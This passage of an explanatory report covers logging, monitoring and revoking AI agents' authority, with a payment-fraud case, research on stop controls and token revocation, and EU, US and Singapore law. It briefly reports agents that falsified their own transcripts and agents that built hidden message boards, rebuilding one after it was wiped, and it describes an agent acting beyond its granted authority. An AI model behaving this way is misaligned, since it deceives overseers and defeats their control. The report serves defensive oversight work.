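If an administrator changed the amount in entry 40, that entry's fingerprint would no longer match the one stored in entry 41. The administrator could hide the change by recalculating every later fingerprint. They could also delete the last few entries, which would leave a shorter but valid chain. The company can guard against both by regularly sending the latest fingerprint to someone outside, such as its auditor. Signatures let an outsider check the entries without trusting the company's system, as long as the company keeps the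 signing key away from both the agent and the administrator.

None of these methods proves that an entry was true when the software wrote it. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified their own transcripts, and a signature would have protected those false entries along with the accurate ones.

They also don't prove that the log is complete. An agent might act through a channel that nobody logs, and Shah and Kathrotia acknowledge that their design doesn't solve this. The manufacturer can check for some gaps by comparing its log with an independent source, such as a bank statement that shows a payment missing from the log.

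Protection also isn't retroactive. If the manufacturer signs its old accounting log today, an auditor can later verify that nobody has changed it since, but the signature doesn't rule out an edit made last month.

### What the checks cost

Nian and colleagues report results for Aegis, a tool by some of the same researchers that checks each call before it runs. Aegis allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, and writes a signed, hash-chained record. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so users wouldn't notice the added delay. When a call is held for review, the delay depends on how quickly the person responds.

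Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in the test and raised false alarms on six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). At that rate, an agent that makes 1,000 calls a day would cause about 12 false alarms a day. Somebody has to examine them, and the tests of permission prompts suggest that people examine such requests less carefully as they receive more of them. Aegis looks for signs of risk in the text of a call. The fraudster's account number would probably have shown none, so the manufacturer would still need a rule about checked accounts.

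The researchers also scanned six open-source agent projects with their own tool and found 617 security problems, 64% of them functions that accept unchecked input from a model. They treat this as indirect evidence that such projects aren't ready for auditing. Only 134 of the findings had the highest confidence rating. When they scanned another project with a later version, the tool automatically classed 90% of its findings as likely false positives.

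Nian and colleagues acknowledge that all their evidence comes from their own tools and that they haven't fully audited a working system. Still, the delay they measured is good evidence that checks don't slow an agent enough to justify leaving them out. Writing the rules and reviewing the refusals will burden a company more than a delay of a few milliseconds per call.

### When the logs are missing

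Investigators can sometimes recover part of what a log would have shown. Nian and colleagues describe a method that slightly shifts each agent's word choices as it writes, in a pattern that depends on a secret key. Someone with the right records can later use these patterns to identify which agent wrote which part of a text, even if nobody kept the agents' names.

In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. In a separate test with all the agents' identifiers removed, it scored 21.5% to 24.5%. That was better than other methods, which scored at most 4.2%, but still too low for an investigator to rely on.

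The company also has to install the method before anything goes wrong. It works on text that agents write, so it might identify the author of a report, but a payment in a database doesn't contain the pattern it relies on. The method also can't recover an approval that nobody recorded or show whether an action complied with a rule.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The current wording of the European Union's AI Act, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, requires "high-risk" systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify risks, identify major changes and monitor the system in use. The article specifies what logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the data that produced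 a match and the people who verified the result.

The Act divides responsibility for keeping the logs between the provider, which develops the system or markets it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* states that providers must keep the logs under their control, as Article 19 sets out. The European Commission's *Article 26*, a summary of deployers' duties, states that deployers must keep logs for at least six months. The full wording, which activeMind.legal reproduces, limits this duty to logs under the deployer's control. It also requires a period suited to the system's purpose, so six months may be too short, and other laws, particularly on data protection, can override the requirement.

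These duties don't apply yet because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cobalt's page *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

| System | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| High-risk because of its use (Annex III), such as recruitment, education or biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
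| High-risk because it is part of a regulated product or is one itself (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |
| Already in use before the relevant date | Only if its design changes significantly afterwards |
| Already in use and intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The manufacturer's payment agent probably isn't high-risk, because paying suppliers isn't one of the listed uses. An agent that screened the company's job applicants probably would be.

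Even for high-risk systems, it is unclear how much detail Article 12 requires. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logging inputs, outputs and tool calls isn't enough when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear delegation or oversight. The argument is sensible, but Article 12's general wording doesn't mention an approver's identity. A company could keep extensive logs to comply with the law and still be unable to tell whether four of its ten rules were followed.

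Companies may also struggle to show that they keep the records they should. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that most mid-sized companies have retention policies. But they often lack proof that those policies cover a particular AI system, or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs.

### Keeping evidence and protecting privacy

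A complete log of the payment agent would contain every email it read, including suppliers' names and bank details and perhaps an employee's message about sick leave. EU data protection law requires companies to collect only the personal data they need and to keep it only as long as they need it. Nian and colleagues recognise this conflict but don't establish which privacy measures would leave enough evidence for an audit.

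The migration note shows why a company might keep more. The technician created it in month 4, and the agent was still acting on it about five months later. If the company had deleted its logs after three months, the investigator might have found the note but not its source. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping the source of a stored memory as long as the agent keeps the memory. Deleting the note when the migration ended would have served both purposes, because the company could then have deleted the source too.

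For other material, the manufacturer can store the short record of each action separately from the full text of the emails behind it. The record would contain the time, the action, its values, the grant and the approver, and the manufacturer could keep it for years. The emails could go into an encrypted store that few people can read, and be deleted sooner unless an investigation is under way. If the hash chain contains only fingerprints of the emails, the manufacturer can delete an email without breaking the chain.

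Shah and Kathrotia also suggest replacing some identifiers with keyed hashes, the kind of code that macaroons use. An investigator with the key could check whether a bank account number from the fraud appears elsewhere in the log. Someone who stole only the log couldn't find the account numbers by trying every possible one. But hashes don't work for material that a person has to read, because the wording can't be recovered from them. The investigator needed to read the sentence in which the fraudster asked for the change.

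## Withdrawing authority

Suppose the finance director learns at 14:05 that the list of checked bank accounts includes some that nobody had checked. She wants the payment agent to stop, so a technician clicks "stop" and the program exits. But the agent's token is still valid, a payment is scheduled for the next morning, and a second agent is still working on a job from the first.

Revoking a grant prevents any program from acting under it, while stopping an agent only ends a running program. If the company revokes the grant but leaves the agent running, the agent keeps proposing payments and every service rejects them. If the company stops the agent but leaves the grant in force, anything that still carries part of the agent's authority can use it.

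### What survives a stop

| What survives | Example at the manufacturer | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens that services check offline | A payment token with 45 minutes left | Expiry, or a block at each service |
| Derived credentials | A second token that the agent obtained with the first | Revoking each one, which requires a list of them |
| Queued jobs | A payment due tomorrow at 08:00 | Deleting the job, or a check when it runs |
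| Scheduled tasks | A timer that restarts the agent every Monday | Switching off the timer |
| Work handed to other agents | A second agent settling a batch of invoices | Stopping that agent too, or refusing its payments |
| Copied secrets | The old shared password in a settings file | Changing the password |
| Instructions in memory | The technician's migration note | Deleting the note and anything the agent derived from it |

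Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, examine three signs that people take as proof that an agent has stopped. A successful cancellation means a service accepted the request to cancel. The end of a process means one program on one machine has finished. Revoking a token means its issuer no longer honours it. All three can happen and a payment that another service has already accepted can still go ahead.

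Unfinished work can also continue after an approval ends. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may repeat an operation because it never learned whether the first attempt succeeded, and that a saved copy of a document remains readable after the agent loses access to the original.

OpenAI faced a version of this problem before the attack on Hugging Face. According to *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's agents had used credentials they legitimately held to turn a shared package repository into a message board. OpenAI halted the experiments and wiped the repository, but within two days newly started agents had built another board, which the attacking agents used.

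### Stop controls in agent frameworks

Even the narrower task of stopping a program often fails. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested the stop controls of six widely used frameworks: LangGraph (Python and JavaScript versions), LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI's Agents SDK and CrewAI. He used small programs without a language model, so that the results would depend only on the framework, and recorded when each action took effect.

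In all six frameworks, an action could take effect after the framework had reported the run cancelled. In the five Python frameworks, this happened when the tool ran on a separate thread, a parallel strand of the program that the framework couldn't interrupt. In three of those five, the same kind of tool stopped properly when the developer wrote it in a style that allows interruption. Whether "cancel" works can therefore depend on how the developer wrote the tool, which the person clicking the button can't see.

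The five frameworks that can pause for approval before an action had a similar flaw. If an agent proposed two actions at once and only one needed approval, the framework held that one but carried out the other during the pause, so rejecting the request came too late to stop the second action. Khan ran 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph and found that all 577 actions scheduled for the same step as the approval went ahead, while none of the 694 scheduled for later did.

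Timeouts varied more between frameworks. Some reported a timeout, but the action still took effect. OpenAI's framework rejected timeouts on tools it couldn't interrupt, which at least warns the developer in advance.

Khan wrote tasks in which an action could go ahead despite the pause. When real models ran the frameworks on these tasks, this happened in 215 of 1,200 runs. In more natural customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time, which avoids the problem. The tests show that the controls can fail, but not how often they fail in companies.

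Khan's remedy is a gate outside the framework that every action must pass through. It added about a millisecond per change and blocked all the violations he had measured, provided that no action could bypass it. The manufacturer's check on each payment can serve as this gate if it refuses calls from cancelled runs.

Protocols that connect agents guarantee even less. Zhan and colleagues compared the documentation and found that an attempt to cancel a task in A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, may not succeed. Under the Model Context Protocol, the receiving program may ignore a cancellation.

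### Stopping the source or stopping everything

When bad data has already spread, an operator also has to decide how much to stop. Zhan and colleagues ran a smart-home service in which an assistant read a corrupted schedule and began sending wrong commands to a lamp. An independent program controlled two other devices. The table shows what happened after an alert 15 seconds into the assistant's work.

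| What the operator stopped | Wrong lamp commands after the alert | Commands completed by the independent program |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13 | 10 |
| The output of the agent that wrote the schedule | 13 | 10 |
| That agent's whole team | 0 | 10 |
| All device commands | 0 | 0 |
| Everything the bad data had reached | 0 | 10 |

Blocking the source achieved nothing, because the assistant had already stored the schedule in its memory. Zhan and colleagues' own system, Airlock, records what each agent has read. Its default setting, shown in the last row, did no better here than shutting down the team. A more selective setting withdrew only the assistant's right to command the lamp. The assistant kept answering questions using the corrupted schedule, because neither setting repaired its memory.

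Tracing also has to keep up with the agents. In a stress test with 63 agents, Airlock's central log fell tens of seconds behind, and only one of 22 runs had no wrong actions after the alert. Airlock did not report containing the fault in any of those runs.

### Authority that nobody granted

Implicit authority is harder to withdraw because there is no grant to cancel. If the manufacturer's staff had noticed the fraud by noon that day, they would have had several ways to react, each with a drawback:

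- They could stop the agent, but the password to the shared account would still be in its settings.
- They could change the password, but the two scripts would fail too, and someone would first have to find any other programs that use it.
- They could remove the account's right to edit supplier records, but the address script needs that right.
- They could give each program its own account, which is the proper solution but takes longer than an afternoon.

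The migration note in the agent's memory was part of the problem as well, and changing a password doesn't delete a note.

In an emergency, the staff could instead block the outcome by having the accounting system refuse all changes to bank details for a day, whichever account or program requests them. Suppliers who had really changed banks would have to wait, but the staff would have time to find out where the authority came from. The address script would keep working if the system could block changes to the bank fields alone, but it would fail if the system could only turn off all editing of supplier records.

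### Fifteen payments after revocation

The agent's new account makes its authority cleaner to withdraw, but timing still matters. Suppose the login server issued the agent a one-hour token at 13:50, the finance director revokes it at 14:05, and the agent makes a payment every three minutes.

A service can check a signed token's signature and expiry time without contacting the login server. This is fast and works even when the server is down, but the service doesn't learn whether anyone has revoked the token. It keeps accepting payments until the token expires at 14:50, 45 minutes after the revocation, which is enough time for about 15 payments.

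Alternatively, the service can check with the login server whether the token is still valid. To save time, it may reuse the result for a minute. If it last checked just before 14:05, it accepts the token until almost 14:06, which leaves time for one payment at most.

| How the service checks | Accepts the token until | Payments after 14:05 |
|---|---|---|
| Offline, with a one-hour token | 14:50 | About 15 |
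| Offline, with a five-minute token | 14:10 at the latest | 2 at most |
| Asks the server and keeps the answer for a minute | 14:06 at the latest | 1 at most |
| Asks the server before every payment | 14:05 | None, apart from any already under way |

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, suggest budgeting for such leftovers in advance:

leftover actions = actions per minute × (token lifetime + delay before the news arrives)

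For a one-hour token and no further delay, this gives ⅓ × 60 = 20 payments in the worst case, when someone revokes the token just after the server issues it. The manufacturer can decide how many unwanted payments it could tolerate and choose the token's lifetime accordingly.

The central ledger's daily limit would also cap the damage, and the ledger can serve as the stop control. If the finance director sets the limit to zero at 14:05, the next request for money fails, even if the token has not expired.

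None of this affects a payment that the accounting system accepted at 13:55 and scheduled for 08:00 the next day. The accounting system no longer needs the agent's token, because it sends the payment through its own connection to the bank. The payment goes out unless the bank gateway checks at 08:00 whether the grant is still in force.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* describes how to make that check. Each version of an agent's authority has a number, and every approved action carries the number of the version it was approved under. In the paper's example, a trading agent places an order under version 41, and it waits in a queue. Before a program submits the order, the agent's trading limit shrinks and the version number rises to 42. The program rejects the order, which needs a new decision under version 42.

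### Ending a grant across several services

Revoking authority in one place doesn't prove that it has ended everywhere. Zhu and Wang propose a procedure for ending one grant across several services and certifying the result. Their goal, "root-scoped quiescence", is that nothing further can happen under that grant, even if the agents that used it are busy with other work. The manufacturer would apply the procedure in four steps.

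1. **Retire the grant.** The register marks version 7 of the payment grant as retired. In the same indivisible step, it freezes a list of the services involved and of the messages then travelling between them. Nobody can issue a token or delegate work under version 7 any more, but existing tokens and queued jobs can still have effects.
2. **Block effects at each service.** The accounting system and the bank gateway each install a rule that refuses actions under version 7. Each records the rule in the same sequence as its payments, so every payment clearly comes before or after it. Payments that a service accepted before its rule stand, but each needs a receipt that identifies the grant and its place in the sequence.
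3. **Account for work in transit.** Every message on the frozen list has a unique number and must have exactly one outcome. A service accepted it into a named job, refused it, or let it expire.
4. **Report the result.** The answer is "stopped", "not stopped" or "cannot tell".

The third step is necessary because each service can truthfully report that it has nothing left to do. The accounting system might check its outgoing messages just before it sends one, and the bank gateway might check its incoming messages just before that one arrives. Both find nothing, and the payment is still on its way. Zhu and Wang therefore require three lists to match:

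messages sent = messages on the frozen list = messages with an outcome

They compare individual numbers and not totals, because one lost message and one duplicate would cancel out in a total.

"Stopped" requires complete evidence from every service on the list. "Not stopped" means the evidence shows a specific problem, such as a job that is still open. "Cannot tell" means some evidence is missing, for instance because a service didn't answer, and a missing answer never counts as "stopped", however long the wait.

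The certificate also doesn't mean that anyone has reversed a payment. Recovering money that left before the block is a separate task.

### A worker with two grantors

Zhu and Wang's main example is a remote worker, a program that does jobs for two grantors, A and B. A's job has put a message in a queue and reserved something at another service. A then cancels the job, revokes the token and sees its own process exit. But the worker still has the message and can turn the reservation into a real effect.

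Suppose A is the manufacturer's purchasing department, B is its payroll department, and the worker sends payments for both. Purchasing can't simply shut the worker down, because salaries would stop. But if it leaves the worker alone because payroll still trusts it, the worker will send purchasing's payment under a grant that purchasing has withdrawn.

The worker may continue a job only if the job has its own sufficient authority from B. Zhu and Wang write down every smallest set of grants that would be enough for it:

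- {A}, {B} means that either grant is enough. The job can continue under B, but only after a new authorisation decision, for exactly the same remaining work and under the current version of B's grant.
- {A, B} means that the job needs both. It has to end when A withdraws.

The salary run relies only on B and isn't affected. The supplier's payment relies only on A, so the worker must drop it. Relabelling that payment from "purchasing" to "payroll" wouldn't help, because payroll never authorised it.

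### What the tests cover

Zhu and Wang built a small version of the system and ran 17 cases. In several of them, they intervened after a worker had scheduled an action. When they only cancelled the job, the worker confirmed the cancellation, but the action still took effect in both runs. It also took effect when they retired the grant without blocking it at the service. When they retired the grant and blocked it at the service, the service refused the action in both runs. It also refused in one case after a restart and in another when a program tried to use an outdated copy of the records.

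All 17 cases ended as expected, and a separately written checker verified all 17 recorded traces. Zhu and Wang then altered traces in 44 ways, for instance by moving a message to after the grant's retirement, and recalculated the fingerprints to match, but the checker rejected all 44.

The tests ran on a local ledger, with harmless records in place of payments and no outside services. Zhu and Wang wrote both the cases and the checker. The procedure covers only registered services and assumes that every action under the grant goes through one of them. If the agent has an unregistered route, the certificate does not cover it. If a registered service offers no way to block an action or find out what happened to it, the answer stays at "cannot tell".

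The manufacturer's list would be short because only a few systems can move its money. The manufacturer would still need its accounting and banking software suppliers to support the block and the receipts.

### Cutting one link in a chain of delegation

In a company with many agents, someone may want to withdraw one delegation and leave the rest in place. Liu and colleagues draw the delegations as a graph, with an arrow from each grantor to the agent it authorises. An agent keeps its authority as long as some unbroken path leads to it from an original grantor. If someone removes the arrow *e* from the graph *G*, the agents that lose authority are

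*T*(*e*) = reach(*G*) ∖ reach(*G* without *e*)

where "reach" means all agents that such a path leads to, and ∖ means "except". In other words, an agent loses its authority only if every path to it used the removed arrow.

Suppose a manufacturer's purchasing and finance departments both authorise an agent that reads documents, and this agent passes some work to a translation agent at another company. If purchasing withdraws its authorisation, both agents keep their authority through finance, but a simpler system that cancels every authorisation that derives from purchasing's would stop them anyway. If only purchasing had authorised the document agent, both agents should stop, but a system that covers only the manufacturer's own agents would not stop the translation agent.

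Liu and colleagues replayed 1,960 withdrawals in test workflows built with LangGraph. In 320 selected cases, the agent had a second grantor. VERA kept the agent running in all of these cases, whereas revoking all authority below the withdrawn grant stopped it in every one. Revoking authority only within one organisation gave the right result in 49% of the 1,960 withdrawals.

The effects of simultaneous withdrawals have to be calculated together. If purchasing and finance both withdraw their authority, the document agent should be cut off, even though neither withdrawal alone would do it. A system that calculates the withdrawals separately and combines the results would leave the agent running. In random graphs, this method missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases.

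VERA calculates which agents should lose authority, but it doesn't notify them or handle work already under way. Zhu and Wang's procedure adds both. VERA's rule also assumes that one grantor is enough, so it gives the wrong answer when an agent needs approval from both departments. The percentages come from controlled test workflows and depend on how often agents in those workflows shared grantors.

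### Authority that depends on current evidence

In the approaches so far, someone has to decide to withdraw authority. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* proposes that authority should also shrink when the evidence that justified it no longer applies. For example, a company may have tested a trading agent in calm markets. If the market becomes turbulent, the test results no longer apply, even though they are genuine and the agent hasn't changed. The system might then lower the agent's limits, require human approval, or restrict it to recommending trades. New evidence can restore the authority, up to a maximum that a person has set.

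The manufacturer could let the agent release payments only if someone has reviewed the list of checked accounts in the past 30 days. Otherwise, the agent could prepare payments but not release them. This might have limited the damage before the finance director noticed anything wrong. It could also hold up every invoice if the employee who reviews the list is on holiday.

The approach works only for conditions that software can observe, and someone has to decide in advance which evidence each permission depends on. The paper tests it only in trading, with a simulated broker.

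### Choosing a method

| Method | When it takes effect | If a central service fails | Work it interrupts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short expiry | When the token runs out | Agents stop as their tokens run out | Jobs that outlast a token, unless the agent renews it |
| Central checking | At the next check, or when a saved answer runs out | The service must refuse all requests or risk accepting a revoked token | Work under the revoked grant |
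| Revoking one link | When the news reaches each service | Services can use saved evidence, which may be out of date | Agents with no other grantor |
| Continued assurance | When software detects a change | Missing evidence may reduce authority | Any work whose evidence lapses, even by mistake |

Each method adds some delay. Central checking adds a request to the server before a call, unless the service has a saved answer. VERA needs more computation, but only when someone revokes a link. Checking the evidence took 46 milliseconds for 200 agents and 464 for 2,000.

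For payments, the manufacturer should check the agent's authority with a central server and refuse the payment if the server doesn't respond, because money sent to the wrong account may never be recovered. For reading the mailbox, a token that expires after five minutes is enough, because a few more minutes of access do little harm. A hospital might choose differently for an agent that orders urgent medication, because refusing every request during a server failure could hurt patients.

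Sometimes it is better to suspend an agent's authority broadly at first and narrow the restriction later. When staff suspect fraud but don't yet know its extent, stopping all payments for an hour does little harm, and they can restore the harmless ones afterwards. The ability to withdraw only specific permissions matters most when a general stop would be so disruptive that staff would hesitate to order it.

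### A revocation drill

The manufacturer can find the remaining gaps by revoking the agent's authority on purpose. It sets up a test supplier whose bank account belongs to the company and has the agent pay it one euro every three minutes. It then creates an example of everything that can survive a stop:

- a payment due the next morning
- a scheduled task
- a job for a second agent
- a derived token
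- a copy of the first token
- a note in memory that tells the agent to pay the test supplier

Someone who didn't build the system revokes the grant, using only the written instructions, and notes the time. They leave the agent running, because a stopped agent would make no payments even if its grant were still valid. The company then keeps trying every route until the queued payment's due time has passed.

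| What the company checks | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|
| The original, copied and derived tokens | No service accepts a payment more than a minute after revocation |
| The queued payment | The bank gateway refuses it and logs the revoked grant as the reason |
| The scheduled task and the second agent | They may run, but no payment goes out |
| The note in memory | It is gone before the agent gets a new grant |
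| The two scripts and any other agents | They work normally throughout |
| Payments accepted before the block | Each has a receipt, and the list matches the bank statement |

The drill fails if any result is missing, even if no unwanted payment appears. Suppose every service refuses the tokens by 14:06, but the queued euro still goes out at 08:00 because the gateway checks only that the request came from the accounting system. The company has to attach the grant's number to every queued payment, make the gateway look up that number before sending the money, and run the drill again.

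## Deciding who in the organisation answers

Someone has to order the revocation drill, read the results and get the gateway repaired. Before the fraud, nobody at the manufacturer had that job for the payment agent. The company still has to decide who answers for the 48,200 euros, which is difficult partly because "responsible" has several meanings.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

A person can be responsible for a loss because they helped cause it, had a duty to prevent it, have to explain it, or have to pay for it. A driver who runs a red light and hits a parked car is usually responsible in all four ways, but when an AI agent does the damage, these responsibilities tend to fall on different people.

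The fraudster caused the manufacturer's loss and owes the money, but the manufacturer may never find him. The table covers everyone else. "Vendor" means the business that sold the manufacturer its agent.

| Party | Helped cause the loss | Had a duty to prevent it | Has to explain | Has to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | No, she no longer released payments | No, once her manager had removed that step | Only what she used to check | No |
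| Agent's owner | Nobody held this job | Would have had the main duty | Would have been the first to explain | Usually not |
| IT team | Yes, through the shared password and the migration note | Yes, to end the access after the migration | Why the agent kept both | Usually not |
| Clerk's manager | Yes, by removing the approval | Yes, to ask what the approval protected | Why they removed it | Usually not |
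| Finance director | Not by any act of hers | Yes, because payments come under her | How the company supervised the agent | Usually not |
| Company | Yes, through its staff and software | Yes, towards its suppliers | To the supplier, the bank and the insurer | Yes, unless it can pass the loss on |
| Vendor | Possibly, if it gave no warning that emails could steer payments | Whatever the contract and the law require | How the product handles outside text | Only if the contract or the law makes it |

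Some of these entries are debatable, but the differences between the columns matter more than any single entry. Investigators who look only for causes will settle on the technician, who shared the password and left the note behind. He has since left the company, so blaming him is easy and changes nothing. If they also look at duties, they will find that nobody was responsible for considering the agent's permissions together.

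The finance director, by contrast, did nothing that contributed to the fraud. But the signing rules put payments under her, so she was responsible for making sure that somebody was supervising the agent, and she did not do so. She can fairly answer for that failure without having to repay the money.

### Four routes to authority in law

The law has its own terms for who may act on a company's behalf. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) summarises the American rules. It isn't a statute, but courts often rely on it, and other legal systems have similar ideas. An "agent" here is legally a person or organisation that acts for another, called the principal. The examples in the table involve a human buyer.

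| Concept | Where the authority comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Express actual authority | What the principal tells the agent | A manager tells the buyer to order 200 bearings |
| Implied actual authority | What the agent reasonably takes the instruction to include | The buyer also arranges delivery |
| Apparent authority | What the principal leads an outsider to reasonably believe | The company privately caps the buyer's orders at 10,000 euros, and a seller who has dealt with the buyer for years accepts an order for 15,000 |
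| Ratification | The principal's acceptance of the act afterwards | The company learns that the buyer exceeded the cap but keeps the bearings |

Implied authority in law depends on something the principal communicated. The payment agent could change bank details because it had a shared password, but "pay the suppliers' invoices" cannot reasonably be read as permission to change where a supplier's money goes. The agent therefore had implicit technical power to make the change but no implied legal authority to do so.

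Like implicit authority, apparent authority can arise without anyone deciding to grant it. But it depends on what outsiders could reasonably believe the agent is authorised to do, not on what the software can do. For example, an agent with no access to the payment system could still have apparent authority to promise a refund.

### Why software fits these rules badly

The Restatement says in a comment that a computer program is an instrument of whoever uses it, not an agent. Several agency rules would also make little sense for a program. Actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, and an agency relationship requires the agent's consent. A human who acts without authority may also have to compensate an outsider who relied on the supposed authority, but a program has no money of its own to do this.

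A court can avoid these problems by treating the program's message as the company's own, as it would a printed letter. It can also ask what the company led the outsider to believe, which is the idea behind apparent authority. Either approach can bind a company to something its authority record doesn't allow.

Suppose a supplier emails to ask whether the manufacturer accepts an 8% price rise, and the agent replies "agreed" from the address the company has always used to confirm orders. The agent's record covers only payments, but the supplier has never seen it. If the supplier reasonably took the reply as the company's answer, the company may have to pay the higher price. To prevent this, the manufacturer has to tell suppliers what the agent may agree to, or stop it from sending such replies.

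The fraudster couldn't use this argument, because he knew that nobody had approved the change. The genuine supplier doesn't need it, because a company that pays the wrong person generally still owes the right one, although the contract or the supplier's carelessness may shift part of the loss.

If the agent grants a customer longer payment terms and the finance department notices but lets them stand for six months, a court might infer that the company ratified them, meaning that it approved them after the fact. Ratification normally requires knowledge of the important facts, so an unread log entry is weak evidence of ratification. The authority record should label and date any later approval so that an auditor doesn't mistake it for authority granted in advance.

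### The airline's chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the ruling that lawyers most often discuss in this area, didn't rely on agency law. It was a small-claims case in British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket, even if they had already travelled, but it linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars for two flights and applied within the 90 days, but didn't get the reduction.

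The tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, a careless false statement, reasonable reliance on it and a resulting loss. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that customers needn't check one part of a website against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees.

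A correct rule elsewhere on the website didn't protect Air Canada, so a correct rule in an internal record, which customers can't see, would probably protect a company even less. Air Canada also weakened its case by citing its terms and conditions without producing them. It offered no figure for the reduced fare either, so Rivers accepted Moffatt's figure. A company that wants to rely on the limits of an agent's authority should expect to have to produce the record.

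The *Moffatt* decision binds no other court, and Air Canada offered little in support of its case. In the commentary *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the lawyer Sookman (2024) describes the ruling as an incremental development of earlier law on pre-programmed tools. The chatbot only gave information, so the ruling does not settle what happens when an agent signs a contract or moves money.

### California's rule on autonomy

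California has ruled out one version of the airline's argument by statute. *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which the governor approved on 13 October 2025, added section 1714.46 to the California Civil Code. Under that section, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue as a defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law firm Baker Botts confirms that the rule took effect on 1 January 2026 and calls it narrow.

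The section explicitly allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. If a supplier sued the manufacturer in California over the missing money, the company couldn't argue that the agent had changed the bank details on its own. It could still argue that the fraudster had deceived it, that the supplier had protected its email badly, or that the vendor had failed to warn of a known weakness. The supplier would still have to prove its case.

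In an analysis, the California Senate Judiciary Committee reported that the technology association TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill. It also noted that existing law already made people responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care. The autonomy defence was therefore weak before the statute banned it. The ban is still useful because it focuses a lawsuit on what people did with the system, which a dated record of the authority they granted helps to show.

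### The European directive on defective products

The EU's Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, counts software as a product. The maker of a defective product is liable for the harm it causes, even if the maker wasn't careless. The directive applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put it into national law. The 1985 directive continues to govern older products.

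The injured person normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Because the maker of an AI system holds most of the evidence, the directive eases this burden. If the claimant presents enough to make the claim plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, subject to protection for trade secrets. A court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

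- The maker doesn't disclose the evidence that the court ordered.
- The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- The product obviously malfunctioned during ordinary or foreseeable use.

If the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The maker can try to rebut any of these presumptions, which is much easier with good logs.

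The manufacturer can't use the directive to recover the stolen 48,200 euros, so it has to rely on its contract with the vendor and on ordinary national law. Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, damage to property that isn't purely professional, or the loss of data they don't use for work. A family could claim, for example, if their house burned down because an agent mismanaged the heating.

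### Owners, registers, limits and reviews

These laws mostly determine which organisation pays. They don't specify which of the manufacturer's employees should have stopped the fraud, so the manufacturer has to assign that duty itself. Companies can combine several arrangements.

| Arrangement | What it might have changed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A named owner for each agent | Someone would have had to accept each new permission | The name means little if the owner can't refuse a change or stop the agent |
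| A register of agents | The IT team could have found the agent when the technician left | It covers only the agents that people enter, and it goes out of date |
| Approval limits like those for staff | Nothing, because the limit existed and the fraudulent payment was below it | An agent can repeat a small mistake many times |
| Independent review | A reviewer could have noticed that one account edited suppliers and paid them | Reviews are costly and occasional |

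The owner should be someone who knows what the agent is supposed to do, which at the manufacturer means the clerk's manager, not a technician. But the manager removed the approval in month 6 because it was slowing down payments. An owner whose team benefits from a faster agent has a reason to widen the agent's authority. The manufacturer could let the manager act alone to stop the agent or narrow its authority, but require the finance director's agreement to widen it.

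A register works best if the company links it to other systems. Each entry could name the owner by job title, a deputy, the authority record in force, the person who can stop the agent and the person who tells outsiders when something goes wrong. When an owner leaves, the personnel system would alert the deputy. If nobody accepts responsibility for the agent within, say, two weeks, the login server would suspend its credentials. This would sometimes stop a useful agent, but without such a rule the manufacturer's agent ran unsupervised for months.

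Approval limits for employees work partly because a dishonest or reckless employee can lose their job. That threat doesn't deter an agent, so its limits need to be tighter than those for a person doing the same work, and they must also cap the daily total.

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI treats assigning duties as one of four main tasks. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026), organisations should assess and limit risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, put technical controls in place, and enable users to act responsibly. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information announced the framework on 22 January in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The government's media authority, IMDA, issued an updated version on 20 May, according to Digital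 Policy Alert's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

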